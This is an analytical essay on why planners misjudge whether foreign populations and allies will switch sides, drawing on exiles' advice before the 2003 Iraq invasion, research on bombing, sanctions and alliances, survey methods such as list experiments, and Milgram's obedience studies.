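The political scientist Stephen Walt included exiles in a broader theory in his book *Revolution and War* (1996). According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Road to War* (1996), he wanted to explain why wars so often follow revolutions, as in France in 1792 and Iran in 1980. He found that the new government and its neighbours each overestimate the threat from the other and how easily force could remove it. Walt calls this a "bizarre combination of optimism and paranoia".

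*Spirals of Suspicion*, Colburn's 1996 review of the book, describes how this happens. After a revolution, governments withdraw their diplomats, spy networks break up and journalists lose access. The revolution's opponents flee abroad, where they tell their hosts that the new regime is both a grave threat and easy to overthrow. They need both claims because few governments would go to war against a harmless regime or an invincible one. Foreign sympathisers travel to the revolutionary state and tell its leaders that their own countries are hostile and ready for revolution. Colburn adds that governments generally treat exiles as experts on their home country even years after the exiles left it.

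Leaders on both sides of the Iran-Iraq war made the same mistake. Howard (2002), in *Will the people of Iraq rise against Saddam?*, recalls that Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 expecting unrest among the Arabs of Khuzestan province. In 1982 Ayatollah Khomeini expected an Iranian advance to set off a rebellion among the Shia of southern Iraq. Both were disappointed. Iranian exiles had gathered in Baghdad and Iraqi exiles in Tehran, but it is hard to know how much either leader relied on them.

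Walt thinks some of these miscalculations are unavoidable, because nobody can easily tell whether a few sympathisers represent a mass movement or only themselves. Ignorance alone would lead governments to underestimate support for a revolt about as often as they overestimated it, but exiles who want an intervention push their estimates upward. This bias isn't enough on its own to produce a war. No major international war followed the American, Mexican and Turkish revolutions, which Walt also studied.

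### The welcome expected in Iraq

RAND's *Applying Machiavellian Discourses to the Wars in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2021) argues that American leaders could have benefited from Machiavelli's advice. Before the 2003 invasion, Kanan Makiya, an Iraqi dissident and Brandeis University professor, told senior officials that Saddam no longer dominated Iraqi society. He predicted that Iraqis would greet the troops with "sweets and flowers", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay *How America Misunderstood Iraqi Politics and Lost the War*. Ahmed Chalabi, who led the Iraqi National Congress, a coalition of exile groups, promised that Iraqis would rise against the regime.

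Senior officials repeated the forecast in public. In February Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, told a congressional committee he was "reasonably certain" that Iraqis would welcome the Americans as liberators. He based this on conversations with Iraqi-Americans in Detroit, and said such a welcome would help keep troop requirements down. Days before the invasion, Vice President Dick Cheney made the same forecast on NBC's *Meet the Press* and named Makiya among the people he had consulted.

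No uprising came. Outside the Beltway's *Non-Uprisings* quotes Daniel Moran's observation that Baghdad had also promised an uprising, against the invaders, and was equally wrong. Most Iraqis kept out of the way and greeted the troops warily. Moran suggests they feared the remnants of the old regime or worried about what foreign rule would mean.

Some Iraqis did celebrate, especially Kurds, so the forecast that Iraqis would greet American troops with flowers wasn't entirely wrong. The more serious mistake was to assume that people who were glad to be rid of Saddam would support an occupation. Hendrickson and Tucker (2005), in *Revisions in Need of Revising*, report that American military officials assumed this, and that Pentagon planners thought they might need as few as 35,000 troops by the autumn of 2003. In January 2005 the United States had 150,000 troops in Iraq.

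Regional specialists disagreed. The Middle East historian Bernard Lewis told Cheney that Iraq was an "already crumbling tyranny". Some officials compared the regime to a crystal goblet that would crack at a tap. FPRI argues that the ruling Ba'ath Party was still strong, citing archival research showing that membership grew by about 38 percent between 1991 and 1996. Those figures are better evidence of the party's reach than of its popularity, because people join a ruling party to get jobs. The regime did fall within weeks, but the officials were wrong to expect Iraq's institutions to survive its fall.

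The main official warning came from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies. *Heads in the Sand* (Lobe, 2007) reports that senior officials received two of the council's studies two months before the invasion of Iraq. The council expected Iraqi groups to fight one another unless an occupying force prevented it, and thought an occupation would probably benefit al-Qaida. These warnings contradicted the plan for a small force and a quick departure, but not the forecast of a welcome, because civil war can still follow when a population welcomes an invasion.

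When the Senate Intelligence Committee published the studies in May 2007, its Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, accused the administration of ignoring "dire warnings" in a committee release, *Rockefeller Unveils Phase II Report* (2007). Christopher Bond, the committee's senior Republican, objected that the report's conclusions picked out the findings that later events had made important (The Washington Times, 2007). His objection has some force. The Sun Journal notes that the analysts also thought an attack on Iraq's weapons programmes would not persuade other governments in the region to give up theirs. Libya gave up its programmes nine months after the invasion, although people dispute how much the war had to do with it. Judging how good the assessments were would require scoring all their predictions.

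### Agents, officials and leaders

Paid agents, like exiles, can make planners too optimistic. If an agency pays an agent to run a network of disaffected officers and he can't find any, he must invent them or lose his income. The intelligence officer who recruited him also looks better if the network exists. Some of Russia's agents in Ukraine apparently took the money and did nothing, but headquarters can't easily discover this until it needs them.

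The INC had a similar financial interest. Rockefeller (2006), in *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report*, told the Senate that the National Security Council had decided in July 2002 to renew the group's funding under Pentagon management. The council did this even though the CIA had warned about hostile intelligence services and the State Department had warned about mismanaged money.

Officials can also get the answer they want without telling anybody to lie. Rockefeller said that policymakers pressured analysts by repeatedly asking them to reconsider whether Iraq was linked to al-Qaida. Suppose a minister asks up to five analysts, one at a time, whether a population will rise, and stops at the first yes. If each analyst has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly saying yes, the minister has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting a mistaken forecast to show his colleagues, even though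 all the analysts are honest.

Leaders also choose which exiles to listen to. Weinstein (2016), in *Iraq, Afghanistan and now Syria*, argues that Western leaders have taken exiles' advice because it agreed with what they already wanted to do. In Iraq, the promise that the population would welcome the invasion made a small force look sufficient. Hendrickson and Tucker doubt that the United States could have sustained the 300,000 to 400,000 troops that critics called for. If they are right, a more pessimistic forecast would have left President Bush to choose between calling off the invasion and going ahead without enough troops to keep order. Leaders who are set on a plan therefore have a strong reason to believe a forecast that makes it look feasible.

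### Distorted forecasts and honest mistakes

Someone distorts a forecast if they knowingly change it, or leave out what would weaken it, to get a decision they want. Because honest people can also be wrong, the outcome alone doesn't show whether someone distorted the forecast. An investigator has to compare what people said with what they knew when they said it.

In a 2008 report, the Senate committee compared officials' statements with hundreds of intelligence documents from before 19 March 2003, according to Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. It did not base its conclusions on what investigators found after the war. The committee concluded that statements by Bush and Cheney about post-war Iraq had not reflected the concerns and uncertainties in the intelligence. That is evidence that they gave the public a distorted picture, but it doesn't show that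 they privately expected trouble. Officials who planned to withdraw most of the troops within months probably believed their own forecast.

The strongest evidence that exiles lied deliberately concerns weapons. According to Rockefeller, the committee's 2006 report on the INC concluded that the group had used defectors to pass on false information to convince Washington that Iraq had banned weapons and links to terrorists. Kerr's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* gives the example of a defector who described a suspected nuclear facility that American intelligence agencies believe he had never visited. Some officials suspected that someone else had told him about it. The report covered only what the INC gave to the intelligence agencies, although the INC had also named officials in Cheney's office and the Pentagon as recipients.

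The INC did not necessarily also lie about the welcome. A man knows whether he has visited a building, but exiles had to guess how Iraqis would respond to an invasion. Chalabi may well have believed what he told the Americans about his country. He went back in 2003 and led his own list of candidates in the December 2005 election, but it won no seats.

### When exiles were right

A planner who ignored exiles altogether would make other mistakes. Castro sailed from exile in Mexico with 81 companions in 1956 and ruled Cuba little more than two years later. In Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026), the political scientists Isabelle DeSisto and Elizabeth Nugent report that 31 percent of revolutionary episodes between 1900 and 2014 involved at least one challenger who had recently been in exile. These episodes lasted longer and killed more people than the others, but weren't necessarily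 more likely to succeed. So exiles often matter, though the study didn't test whether they forecast well. DeSisto and Nugent also cite research showing that Venezuelan activists called for foreign intervention more often after they went into exile. Exile may have changed their minds, or it may have made it safer to say what they already thought.

Exiles contributed to some of the better thinking about Iraq. They staffed much of the State Department's Future of Iraq Project, and one of its working groups warned that the regime's fall could lead immediately to looting and killing. Hendrickson and Tucker summarise critics who say that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, ignored the project and that the administration kept its director off the team preparing to run Iraq.

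Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes. After defecting to Jordan in 1995, he told United Nations inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. American officials often cited his defection as proof of how much Iraq had hidden, but said much less about his statement that the weapons were gone. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that he had been broadly right. Kamel's case also supports Machiavelli's other warning, about loyalty. When Saddam promised him a pardon, he returned to Iraq and was killed within days.

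### Checking a source

An analyst can start by asking when the source left and whom he has spoken to since. Chalabi left Iraq as a boy in 1958 and Makiya left in the late 1960s, so neither had lived through the sanctions of the 1990s, though Chalabi had spent time in the Kurdish north. Kamel had left days before his interviews. But this check would have badly misled analysts in 1978, because Khomeini had been out of Iran for fourteen years and still judged his following better than the CIA did.

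The analyst should also ask what the source gains if she believes him. Kamel wanted to replace Saddam, and claiming that Iraq still had the weapons would have made him more useful to the Americans. He said Iraq no longer had them, which made his statement more credible. A claim that serves the source's interests adds little evidence. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a population is ready to rise. An exile would say it is ready 95 percent of the time if it is, and 80 percent of the time if it isn't. If he says it is ready, she should raise her estimate only to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.72), or about 12 percent.

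If she then heard the same thing from nineteen of his colleagues and treated each as an independent witness, she would reach 78 percent. She would be badly wrong if all twenty were repeating one rumour. American analysts made this kind of mistake in 2002, when they used false information from an INC source to corroborate a claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories.

Signs of actual defection, such as a garrison refusing orders, are more useful than what exiles say, provided the analyst hears of them from someone the exiles don't control. If a garrison is ten times as likely to mutiny in a country that is ready to rise as in one that isn't, a single confirmed mutiny would raise her estimate that the country is ready from 10 percent to 53 percent. In Iran in 1978, strikes and marches were better grounds for believing Khomeini than anything he said from France.

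She can also look up the source's earlier forecasts. Six months before the invasion of Iraq, Howard pointed out that the INC had already tried to start a revolt. In March 1995 its militia and a Kurdish party attacked Iraqi troops in the north, expecting uprisings in Mosul and Kirkuk and mass defections from the army, but neither happened.

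## What large datasets and surveys show about bombing, sanctions, alliances and side-switching

An analyst who doubts an exile's promise of an uprising can also check how often such uprisings have happened elsewhere. Researchers have compiled data on dozens of bombing campaigns, hundreds of sanctions episodes and nearly two centuries of wars that tested an alliance, and have surveyed thousands of people who lived through bombing or occupation. Most of these studies measure whether a government gave in or an ally kept its word. Very few measure how many people changed sides, so a planner who uses a success rate from this research has to check which outcome it counts as success.

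### Bombed civilians

The idea that bombing would turn civilians against their rulers predates most bombing of civilians. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), an essay on the theory of strategic airpower, traces the idea to a desperate wish to avoid another stalemate like the trenches of the First World War. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), the Italian general Giulio Douhet proposed flying over the trenches to attack cities. He predicted that their inhabitants would rise up and demand peace to save themselves.

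In June and July 1945, weeks after the German surrender, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed 3,711 civilians in 34 towns and cities in the western occupation zones. Some of these places had not been bombed, while others had been hit with up to 50,000 tons of bombs. *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), the Survey's report, estimated that Allied raids had killed or injured about 1.1 million civilians, far fewer than the several million people had generally expected.

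The interviewers asked whether people had ever reached a point where they simply did not want to go on with the war. Fifty percent said yes in unbombed towns, 56 percent in lightly bombed towns and 60 percent in heavily bombed ones. Light bombing lowered morale, and much heavier bombing lowered it only slightly further. The Survey attributed this partly to the most demoralised people leaving the worst-hit cities, and partly to heavy bombing making those who stayed too apathetic to resist Nazi control.

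In a separate sample, which was asked about the raids themselves, 60 percent said that bombing had made them not want to go on. The Survey thought the two results strongly confirmed each other. Both suggest that bombing lowered morale, but the comparison between towns suggests an effect of 10 percentage points, while people's own explanations suggest up to 60. The true effect probably lies between these figures. People in unbombed towns also heard about the raids and had to house evacuees, which probably narrowed the gap between towns. The 60 percent is probably inflated, since the interviewers had steered the conversation to bombing and Germans talking to an occupying power had reason to say they had tired of the war.

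Very few Germans acted on these feelings in a way the police noticed. In 1944 the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, arrested about one adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence. Many opponents must have escaped arrest, and the Survey found organised opposition groups in most cities, but one in 1,200 is still far below one in two. Most Germans, like the discontented conscript, obeyed or turned passive, and low morale mostly showed up as somewhat lower factory output. The Survey attributed this to Nazi terror, propaganda and German habits of obedience. It found that discontent seriously endangered the war effort only in the closing months of the war, when Germany was losing territory.

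Bombing didn't rally the Germans either. In a close reading of 500 interviews, the Survey found no case in which bombing had permanently raised morale, and a temporary rise in only 2 percent. Germans directed much of their anger at Nazi leaders for failing to stop the bombers. The Survey acknowledged that interviews conducted during the war might have found more short-lived defiance.

The Survey found much the same in Japan, where 64 percent of the people it questioned said that before the surrender they had come to feel unable to go on with the war, most often because of air attacks. But tradition and the police kept them obedient until the end.

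Germany and Japan were fighting total wars under harsh governments, so they may be unusual cases. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape compared strategic bombing campaigns from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians so that their government will give in, from denial, which destroys the government's ability to achieve its military aims. He concluded that punishment hardly ever works and that denial sometimes does. Pape later wrote that in more than thirty such campaigns, bombing had never driven a population into the streets to demand anything. The weakness of this kind of study is that it depends on the researcher's judgment of why each government gave in. For example, Pape thinks Japan surrendered mainly because its leaders lost hope of defeating an invasion, while many historians give more weight to the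 atomic bombs.

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, statistically tested all the attempts they could identify to coerce a country from the air between 1917 and 1999. They counted 19 successes in 53 cases, or 36 percent, according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013), where success meant that the target gave in to the demand. Coercion was more likely to work when the target's armed forces were vulnerable. The vulnerability of its civilians made no difference, though with only 53 cases the test could have missed a modest effect of civilian suffering. Coercion was less likely to work when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, so 36 percent is too high a starting point for a campaign like the one against Iran in 2026. The figure also measures how often governments conceded, not how often populations rose up.

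Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin's (2018) study of South Vietnam comes closer to measuring allegiance. American planners graded each hamlet's security by feeding the answers to a long questionnaire into a formula and rounding the result, and the grade affected where bombs fell. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets whose scores fell just on either side of a rounding point, which were almost alike except that some were bombed more than others. In the more heavily bombed hamlets, communist military and political activity increased, and people took less part in non-communist civic life. This design makes it hard to argue that the bombs simply fell on hamlets that were already hostile. But these people lived under a government that the bombers were trying to help, so the result doesn't show how Iranians will respond when a foreign enemy bombs Tehran.

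### How many sanctions succeed

Sanctions may persuade a government that its policy isn't worth the cost, or lead its people to press it to change course or overthrow it. In 1985, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott published the best-known count of how often sanctions work, which they updated in 1990. The updated count covers 115 cases that began between 1914 and 1990. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. Forty cases, or 35 percent, met that standard. Attempts to destabilise a government succeeded more often, in 11 of 21 cases.

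In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the forty successes and accepted only five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no more credible reason for conceding.

| Counting rule | Successes | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 40 | 115 | 35% |
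| Leave out 6 trade disputes | 34 | 109 | 31% |
| Count 8 cases with no real concession as failures | 26 | 109 | 24% |
| Leave out 3 cases with unclear causes | 23 | 106 | 22% |
| Count 18 cases decided by force as failures | 5 | 106 | 5% |

Most of the fall comes from the 18 cases that Pape attributes to force, and some of these are debatable. White minority rule in Rhodesia ended in 1979, fourteen years after sanctions began. Pape credits the guerrilla war, because the sanctions had done little harm to the economy for ten years. He thinks Britain and France withdrew from Egypt in the Suez crisis of 1956 because the Soviet Union threatened them with nuclear attack, but many historians think American financial pressure on Britain mattered more. The disagreement is also partly about standards, since Pape asks whether sanctions can work on their own, while Hufbauer and colleagues gave them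 credit for a modest contribution.

Pape didn't re-examine the 75 failures, so his correction could only lower the success rate. If four of those should have been counted as successes, his rate would rise from 5 to 8 percent. Elliott defended the original findings in 1998, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

The 11 governments that sanctions supposedly destabilised are the most useful cases for a planner who expects people to turn on their ruler. Pape attributes nine of these outcomes to force. Four involved guerrillas, a foreign army or the threat of an invasion, and five involved coups that he describes as American-sponsored, in Iran, Laos, Brazil, South Vietnam and Chile. Historians dispute how much Washington had to do with some of these coups. But officers who turned against their government often had better grounds for acting than a failing economy. American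 officials told the South Vietnamese generals who overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem in 1963 that the United States would not oppose them and would support a new regime. The rebels in Basra in 1991 had no comparable promise about what outsiders would do.

The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, 2007) uses 174 case studies and again finds at least partial success in about a third of them. But the success rate for regime change is 31 percent, down from 52 percent for destabilisation in the earlier edition.

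Newer datasets are much larger. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions project lists more than 1,400 episodes between 1945 and 2005, including threats that nobody carried out. A list of only imposed sanctions leaves out some of the easiest successes, in which a government gave in to the threat alone. The Global Sanctions Data Base relies largely on official statements to judge success, so its ratings partly reflect governments' own judgments of whether their sanctions worked. In both projects, sanctions can count as successful even if the population never turned against its rulers.

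### Whether sanctions rally people to their government

Critics of sanctions often predict a rally effect. Survey experiments can test this by telling a random group of respondents about sanctions and comparing their answers with the other respondents'.

Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit (2018) found that the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods from settlements in the West Bank raised Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. When the researchers described hypothetical sanctions of varying severity, people became more willing to make concessions only if a friendly country imposed a complete boycott. Timothy Frye (2019), however, found little sign in survey experiments that sanctions rallied Russians behind their government. Russia had been under Western sanctions since it annexed Crimea in 2014.

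Sanctions sometimes rally people behind their government, but not reliably enough for a forecaster to assume they will. Neither experiment can show what happens after years of shortages. The labels cost most Israelis almost nothing, and Russians had already heard about the sanctions many times before an interviewer mentioned them.

### How often allies keep their promises

Loyalty is easier to measure among allies, because a treaty states in advance what each government has promised. Even so, estimates of how often allies keep these promises in war have ranged from a quarter to three-quarters of the time.

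Studies in the 1980s found that only about a quarter of allies joined their partners' wars. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many of the allies that stayed out had never promised to fight. Some treaties apply only to a named enemy or region, and others require only neutrality. After checking what each treaty required, they found that states kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time.

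The earlier count covered wars only up to 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended it to 2003, and the rate at which allies honoured their treaties fell to 50 percent overall and 41 percent for treaties that promise to defend an ally. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for Norway's defence research establishment, examines why. There were 59 tests of defence treaties before 1945 and 43 afterwards, and Storm's percentages imply that allies honoured about 36 of the earlier ones (61 percent) and only 6 of the later ones (14 percent).

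Part of the fall comes from how researchers count. This dataset counts a defence promise as kept only if the state fights beside its ally, either contributing at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 people in battle. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States sent a large naval force and escorted Taiwan's supply ships, and China's attempt to cut off the islands failed. The dataset counts this as a broken promise. It also counts two American promises in the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, because the United States had promised to defend both countries, though it could hardly have kept both promises.

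The wars are not a fair sample either. Only 19 percent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were tested, compared with 53 percent in the earlier period. NATO has never been tested under the dataset's rules, which require a war between states. The attacks of 11 September 2001 do not count because a terrorist group carried them out. An aggressor who expects an ally to fight is likely to pick another target. If so, the rate at which allies fought is low partly because aggressors attacked countries whose allies they correctly expected to stay out.

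The newest study, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), finds that allies honoured about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war over two hundred years. Reliability is lower after 1945, especially for alliances with many members, but a small number of closely related cases account for that drop. A forecaster could reasonably start at two-thirds and then look for reasons to go lower. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) finds that states are more likely to break their promises when their power or policymaking process has changed since they signed.

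These rates don't separate allies who stay out of a war from allies who join the enemy. Italy, allied with Austria-Hungary since 1882, stayed neutral when the First World War began in 1914, then attacked Austria-Hungary in 1915. If Austria-Hungary's enemies had known only that Italy was an unreliable ally, they couldn't have predicted whether it would stay neutral or join them.

### Armed groups that change sides

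*Capturing group alignments* (Otto, Scharpf and Gohdes, 2020) introduces a dataset that records when, between 1989 and 2007, major armed groups in civil wars in Africa, Asia and the Middle East fought alongside a government, fought against it or did neither. Researchers had previously assumed that a group stayed for or against the government throughout a war.

A forecaster using such data must choose whether to measure switching per group or per year. If 100 groups are each active for eight years and 20 of them switch once, the switching rate is 20 percent per group but 2.5 percent per group per year. A planner estimating whether a particular militia will switch this year should start near 2.5 percent, even though a historian of the same wars could accurately call switching common.

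Otto (2018) argues in *The Grass Is Always Greener?* that groups with the capacity to switch sides are more likely to do so when the state is weak and when many other groups are on the same side. Seymour draws on Sudan in *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars* to argue that groups in weak states switch for material gain or for military help in local struggles. Both arguments fit Capua, which joined Hannibal for territory and then attacked its neighbour.

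Commanders have also switched sides in Sudan's current war, which began in 2023. Abu Aqla Keikal, a militia commander, joined the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) that year and took his men over to the army in October 2024. TIMEP's *Sudan War* (2025) describes how civilians suffer extreme violence from both sides as warlords change allegiance. After Keikal defected, the RSF attacked villages in his home region, harming many people who had no part in his decision. ACLED's *How is RSF infighting reshaping the war in Sudan?* reports that two more senior commanders have since defected to the army. Both came from a clan central to the RSF's support, so an analyst who assumed that the core group would stay loyal would not have predicted their defections.

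Forecasters can badly underestimate the chance of this kind of switch, as happened during the American occupation of Iraq. In August 2006 a Marine intelligence officer reported that the United States had little prospect of securing Anbar, a mainly Sunni province in the west. Within weeks, tribal leaders there announced an alliance with the Americans against al-Qaida in Iraq, which had been killing sheikhs and taking over their smuggling routes. By 2008 the United States was paying about 100,000 Iraqis, many of them former insurgents, to work as local guards. Some Anbar tribes had tried to break with al-Qaida earlier, but al-Qaida had killed their leaders before anyone could protect them. The bad conditions that the officer correctly reported also gave the sheikhs a reason to change sides.

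### Asking people without asking them directly

In early 2011 Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in Afghanistan's mainly Pashtun provinces, where a frank answer about the Taliban could get someone killed. Interviewers instead asked about policies such as prison reform. They told some men that the Taliban supported the policy, told others that the foreign forces did, and named no supporter to the rest. If approval is higher among the men who heard the Taliban named than among those who heard no supporter named, some of them must think well of the Taliban, and the survey can detect this without anyone having to say so.

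Their 2013 article reports that men who said foreign forces had harmed them or their families were less supportive of those forces and more supportive of the Taliban. Men whom the Taliban had harmed did not become more supportive of the foreign forces. This is discouraging for an outside power, which can't count on its enemy's cruelty to win it support. But the survey covered only men in areas where the Taliban recruited. The harm also wasn't randomly assigned, and foreign troops may have raided more often in villages that already favoured the Taliban.

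Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro (2021) found a more even pattern in Iraq, using military records of tips from civilians. The American-led coalition received more tips after insurgents killed civilians and fewer after it killed civilians itself. Iraqis may have differed from rural Pashtuns, but phoning in a tip also requires less than changing loyalty, since someone can report a bomb on his street without supporting the coalition.

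The Afghan survey also included a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a view without revealing which of them do. Interviewers read 918 men a list of three groups or programmes, including the Karzai government, and asked how many they broadly supported, but not which ones. The average was 1.52. Another 918 men heard the same list with the foreign forces added, and their average was 1.57. The men were assigned to the two lists at random, so the difference of 0.05 implies that about 5 percent supported the foreign forces.

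This protection makes the 5 percent estimate less precise. Its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 15 percent. If interviewers had asked all 1,836 men directly, the margin would have been about 2 points, but many of the men might have lied.

The list also stops protecting a man who gives the lowest or highest possible answer. A third group of 918 men heard the original three items plus the Taliban. Answering "none" would have revealed that a man didn't support the Taliban, and answering "four" that he did. Nobody gave either answer, although about a fifth of the group that heard only the original three items had answered "none". This is very good evidence that the men were afraid to reveal their views, but it also meant that the researchers couldn't measure support for the Taliban this way.

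List experiments in Russia suggest how much governments' popularity depends on such fear. In early 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues used them to estimate that about 80 percent of Russians supported Vladimir Putin. This was within 10 points of the result from direct questions, so most of his popularity was apparently real. In April 2022, soon after the full invasion of Ukraine, Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub found that 68 percent of an online sample said they supported the war when asked directly, but a list experiment gave an estimate of 53 percent. Some of that gap may come from the method. Frye's group warned in a follow-up study that people sometimes undercount when a list is longer, even if the extra item is harmless.

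### From answers to conduct

Even if the 53 percent figure is right, some of the other 47 percent were probably indifferent and others afraid, so it would be a mistake to forecast that this group would act against the war.

Surveys commissioned by the Kremlin sort Russians by likely conduct as well as opinion, according to RUSI's *Russia Through the Kremlin's Eyes*, written by Jack Watling during the first year of the war in Ukraine. "Cosmopolitans", 12 to 15 percent of the population, form the core of the active opposition. "Nihilists", a little over 10 percent, also dislike the government but are passive and unlikely to help. A simple approval question would have put both groups together. The pollsters worried most about the fifth to a quarter of Russians who fervently supported the war, because this group had the most reason to be angry about failure. The most serious armed challenge to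 the Russian leadership did come from the pro-war camp, in June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his men towards Moscow after months of criticising how the war was being fought.

The wording of a question can distort a poll as badly as respondents' fear. In private polls from August and October 2022, Watling found a significant rise in the share of Russians who said they valued independent media. When the pollsters asked what "independent" meant, most people said it meant media that confirmed their own views, and they named state television among the most independent sources. A foreign analyst who saw only the first result might have mistaken it for growing dissent. Watling adds that the Kremlin had misread Ukrainian society and might be misreading its own domestic polls.

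Survey answers probably predict behaviour better when the action is easy, private and soon. A man who says he supports the government will probably vote for it next week, since voting is easy and doesn't depend on what his neighbours do. Whether he would join an uprising depends on circumstances he hasn't faced, so he can only guess, even if he answers honestly.

Survey answers can still help forecast what somebody else will do. Kentaro Hirose, Imai and Lyall (2017) used the Afghan survey to predict violence and found that villages where men were more favourable to the foreign forces later suffered more Taliban attacks. They also estimated attitudes in 14,606 villages that no interviewer had visited, which improved predictions of attacks there by 20 to 30 percent over a standard model. The Taliban may have been choosing villages they thought were helping the enemy. If so, the survey answers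 helped identify which villages were in danger, but not whether the villagers had actually helped anyone.

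## Testing the forecasters: predicted and observed obedience, persuasion and political change

Researchers can test how well people predict behaviour in an unfamiliar situation by describing it to one group, putting another group in it, and comparing the first group's forecasts with what the second group did. The best-known such comparison comes from a psychology laboratory at Yale University.

### Milgram's forecasters

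In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited people from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he told them was a study of memory. Each volunteer acted as a teacher. An experimenter told him to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time, from 15 volts to 450. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the version Milgram describes in *The Perils of Obedience*, the man grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be released at 150, screamed at 285 and soon afterwards went silent. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue.

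Milgram had asked psychiatrists, students and other adults beforehand what would happen, and they expected almost everyone to refuse. The psychiatrists thought most teachers would stop by 150 volts, 4 percent would reach 300, and about one in a thousand would go to the end. Twenty-five of the 40 teachers went to the end. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports a similar error by fourteen Yale psychology students, whose forecasts of how many would go to the end ranged from 0 to 3 percent. In that study, in which the man only pounded on the wall, 26 of 40 teachers did.

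A forecaster who gave each of the first 40 teachers a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing would have had a Brier score of 0.62. Giving each teacher a 50 percent chance, which requires no knowledge of people, would have produced a better score of 0.25.

The teacher was serving the experimenter, and the learner's pleas were the pressure to abandon the experimenter. The forecasters overrated that pressure. A teacher who gave in would have quit rather than switched sides, since the learner only wanted him to stop. Funder explains in *Contrary to Belief, Not Everyone Will Blindly Follow Orders* that Milgram saw the experiment as a contest between the experimenter's orders and the learner's pleas. Milgram's forecasters seem to have thought mainly about the pleas. A planner might make a similar mistake by counting his own bombs and leaflets but forgetting the ruler's police.

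In another version, Milgram let 40 teachers choose the shock level themselves. They gave less than 60 volts on average, and only one went to the maximum, a proportion within the range the Yale students had forecast. So the forecasters had a fair idea of how people behave when left alone, but wrongly expected them to behave the same way under orders.

A listener in the laboratory could have made the same mistake. One teacher, whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi, said after the 180-volt shock that he wasn't going to kill the man. He kept objecting and asked the experimenter to accept responsibility, but went on to 450 volts. Other teachers pressed the switches as briefly as they could and later told an interviewer that this had asserted their humanity. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a new analysis of the recordings, which found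 that seemingly obedient teachers broke the study's rules most of the time.

### How far the 65 percent figure can be trusted

People who cite Milgram usually give a figure of about 65 percent, but he ran 23 versions of the experiment and the results varied enormously. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the 21 versions in which going to 450 volts meant obeying. Overall, 43.6 percent of 740 teachers did so. Some of the versions were:

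| Situation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Teacher reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Learner protests from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |

The psychiatrists' forecast of one in a thousand would have been too low in all 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, but the size of the error depends heavily on the version. Most teachers stopped after two colleagues refused, as we would expect if many of them had low thresholds. Obedience also fell sharply when the experimenter was absent, even though he had no power to punish anybody when he was present. Because he lacked that power, the experiments don't measure how much harder it is to disobey an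 armed officer.

Researchers also dispute whether the teachers thought the shocks were real. Milgram wrote that nearly all of them did, and that on average they rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) uses an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions, teachers who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) adds that in 91 conversations recorded just after the sessions, most of the obedient teachers said they hadn't thought the man was really being harmed. Some may have said so because it was embarrassing to admit otherwise.

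The psychiatrists were forecasting what people would do to a man in real pain, so obedience by teachers who saw through the act doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. But even if half of the 25 obedient teachers had seen through it, about 30 percent of the whole group would still have gone to the end believing the shocks were real, roughly 300 times the share the psychiatrists had forecast.

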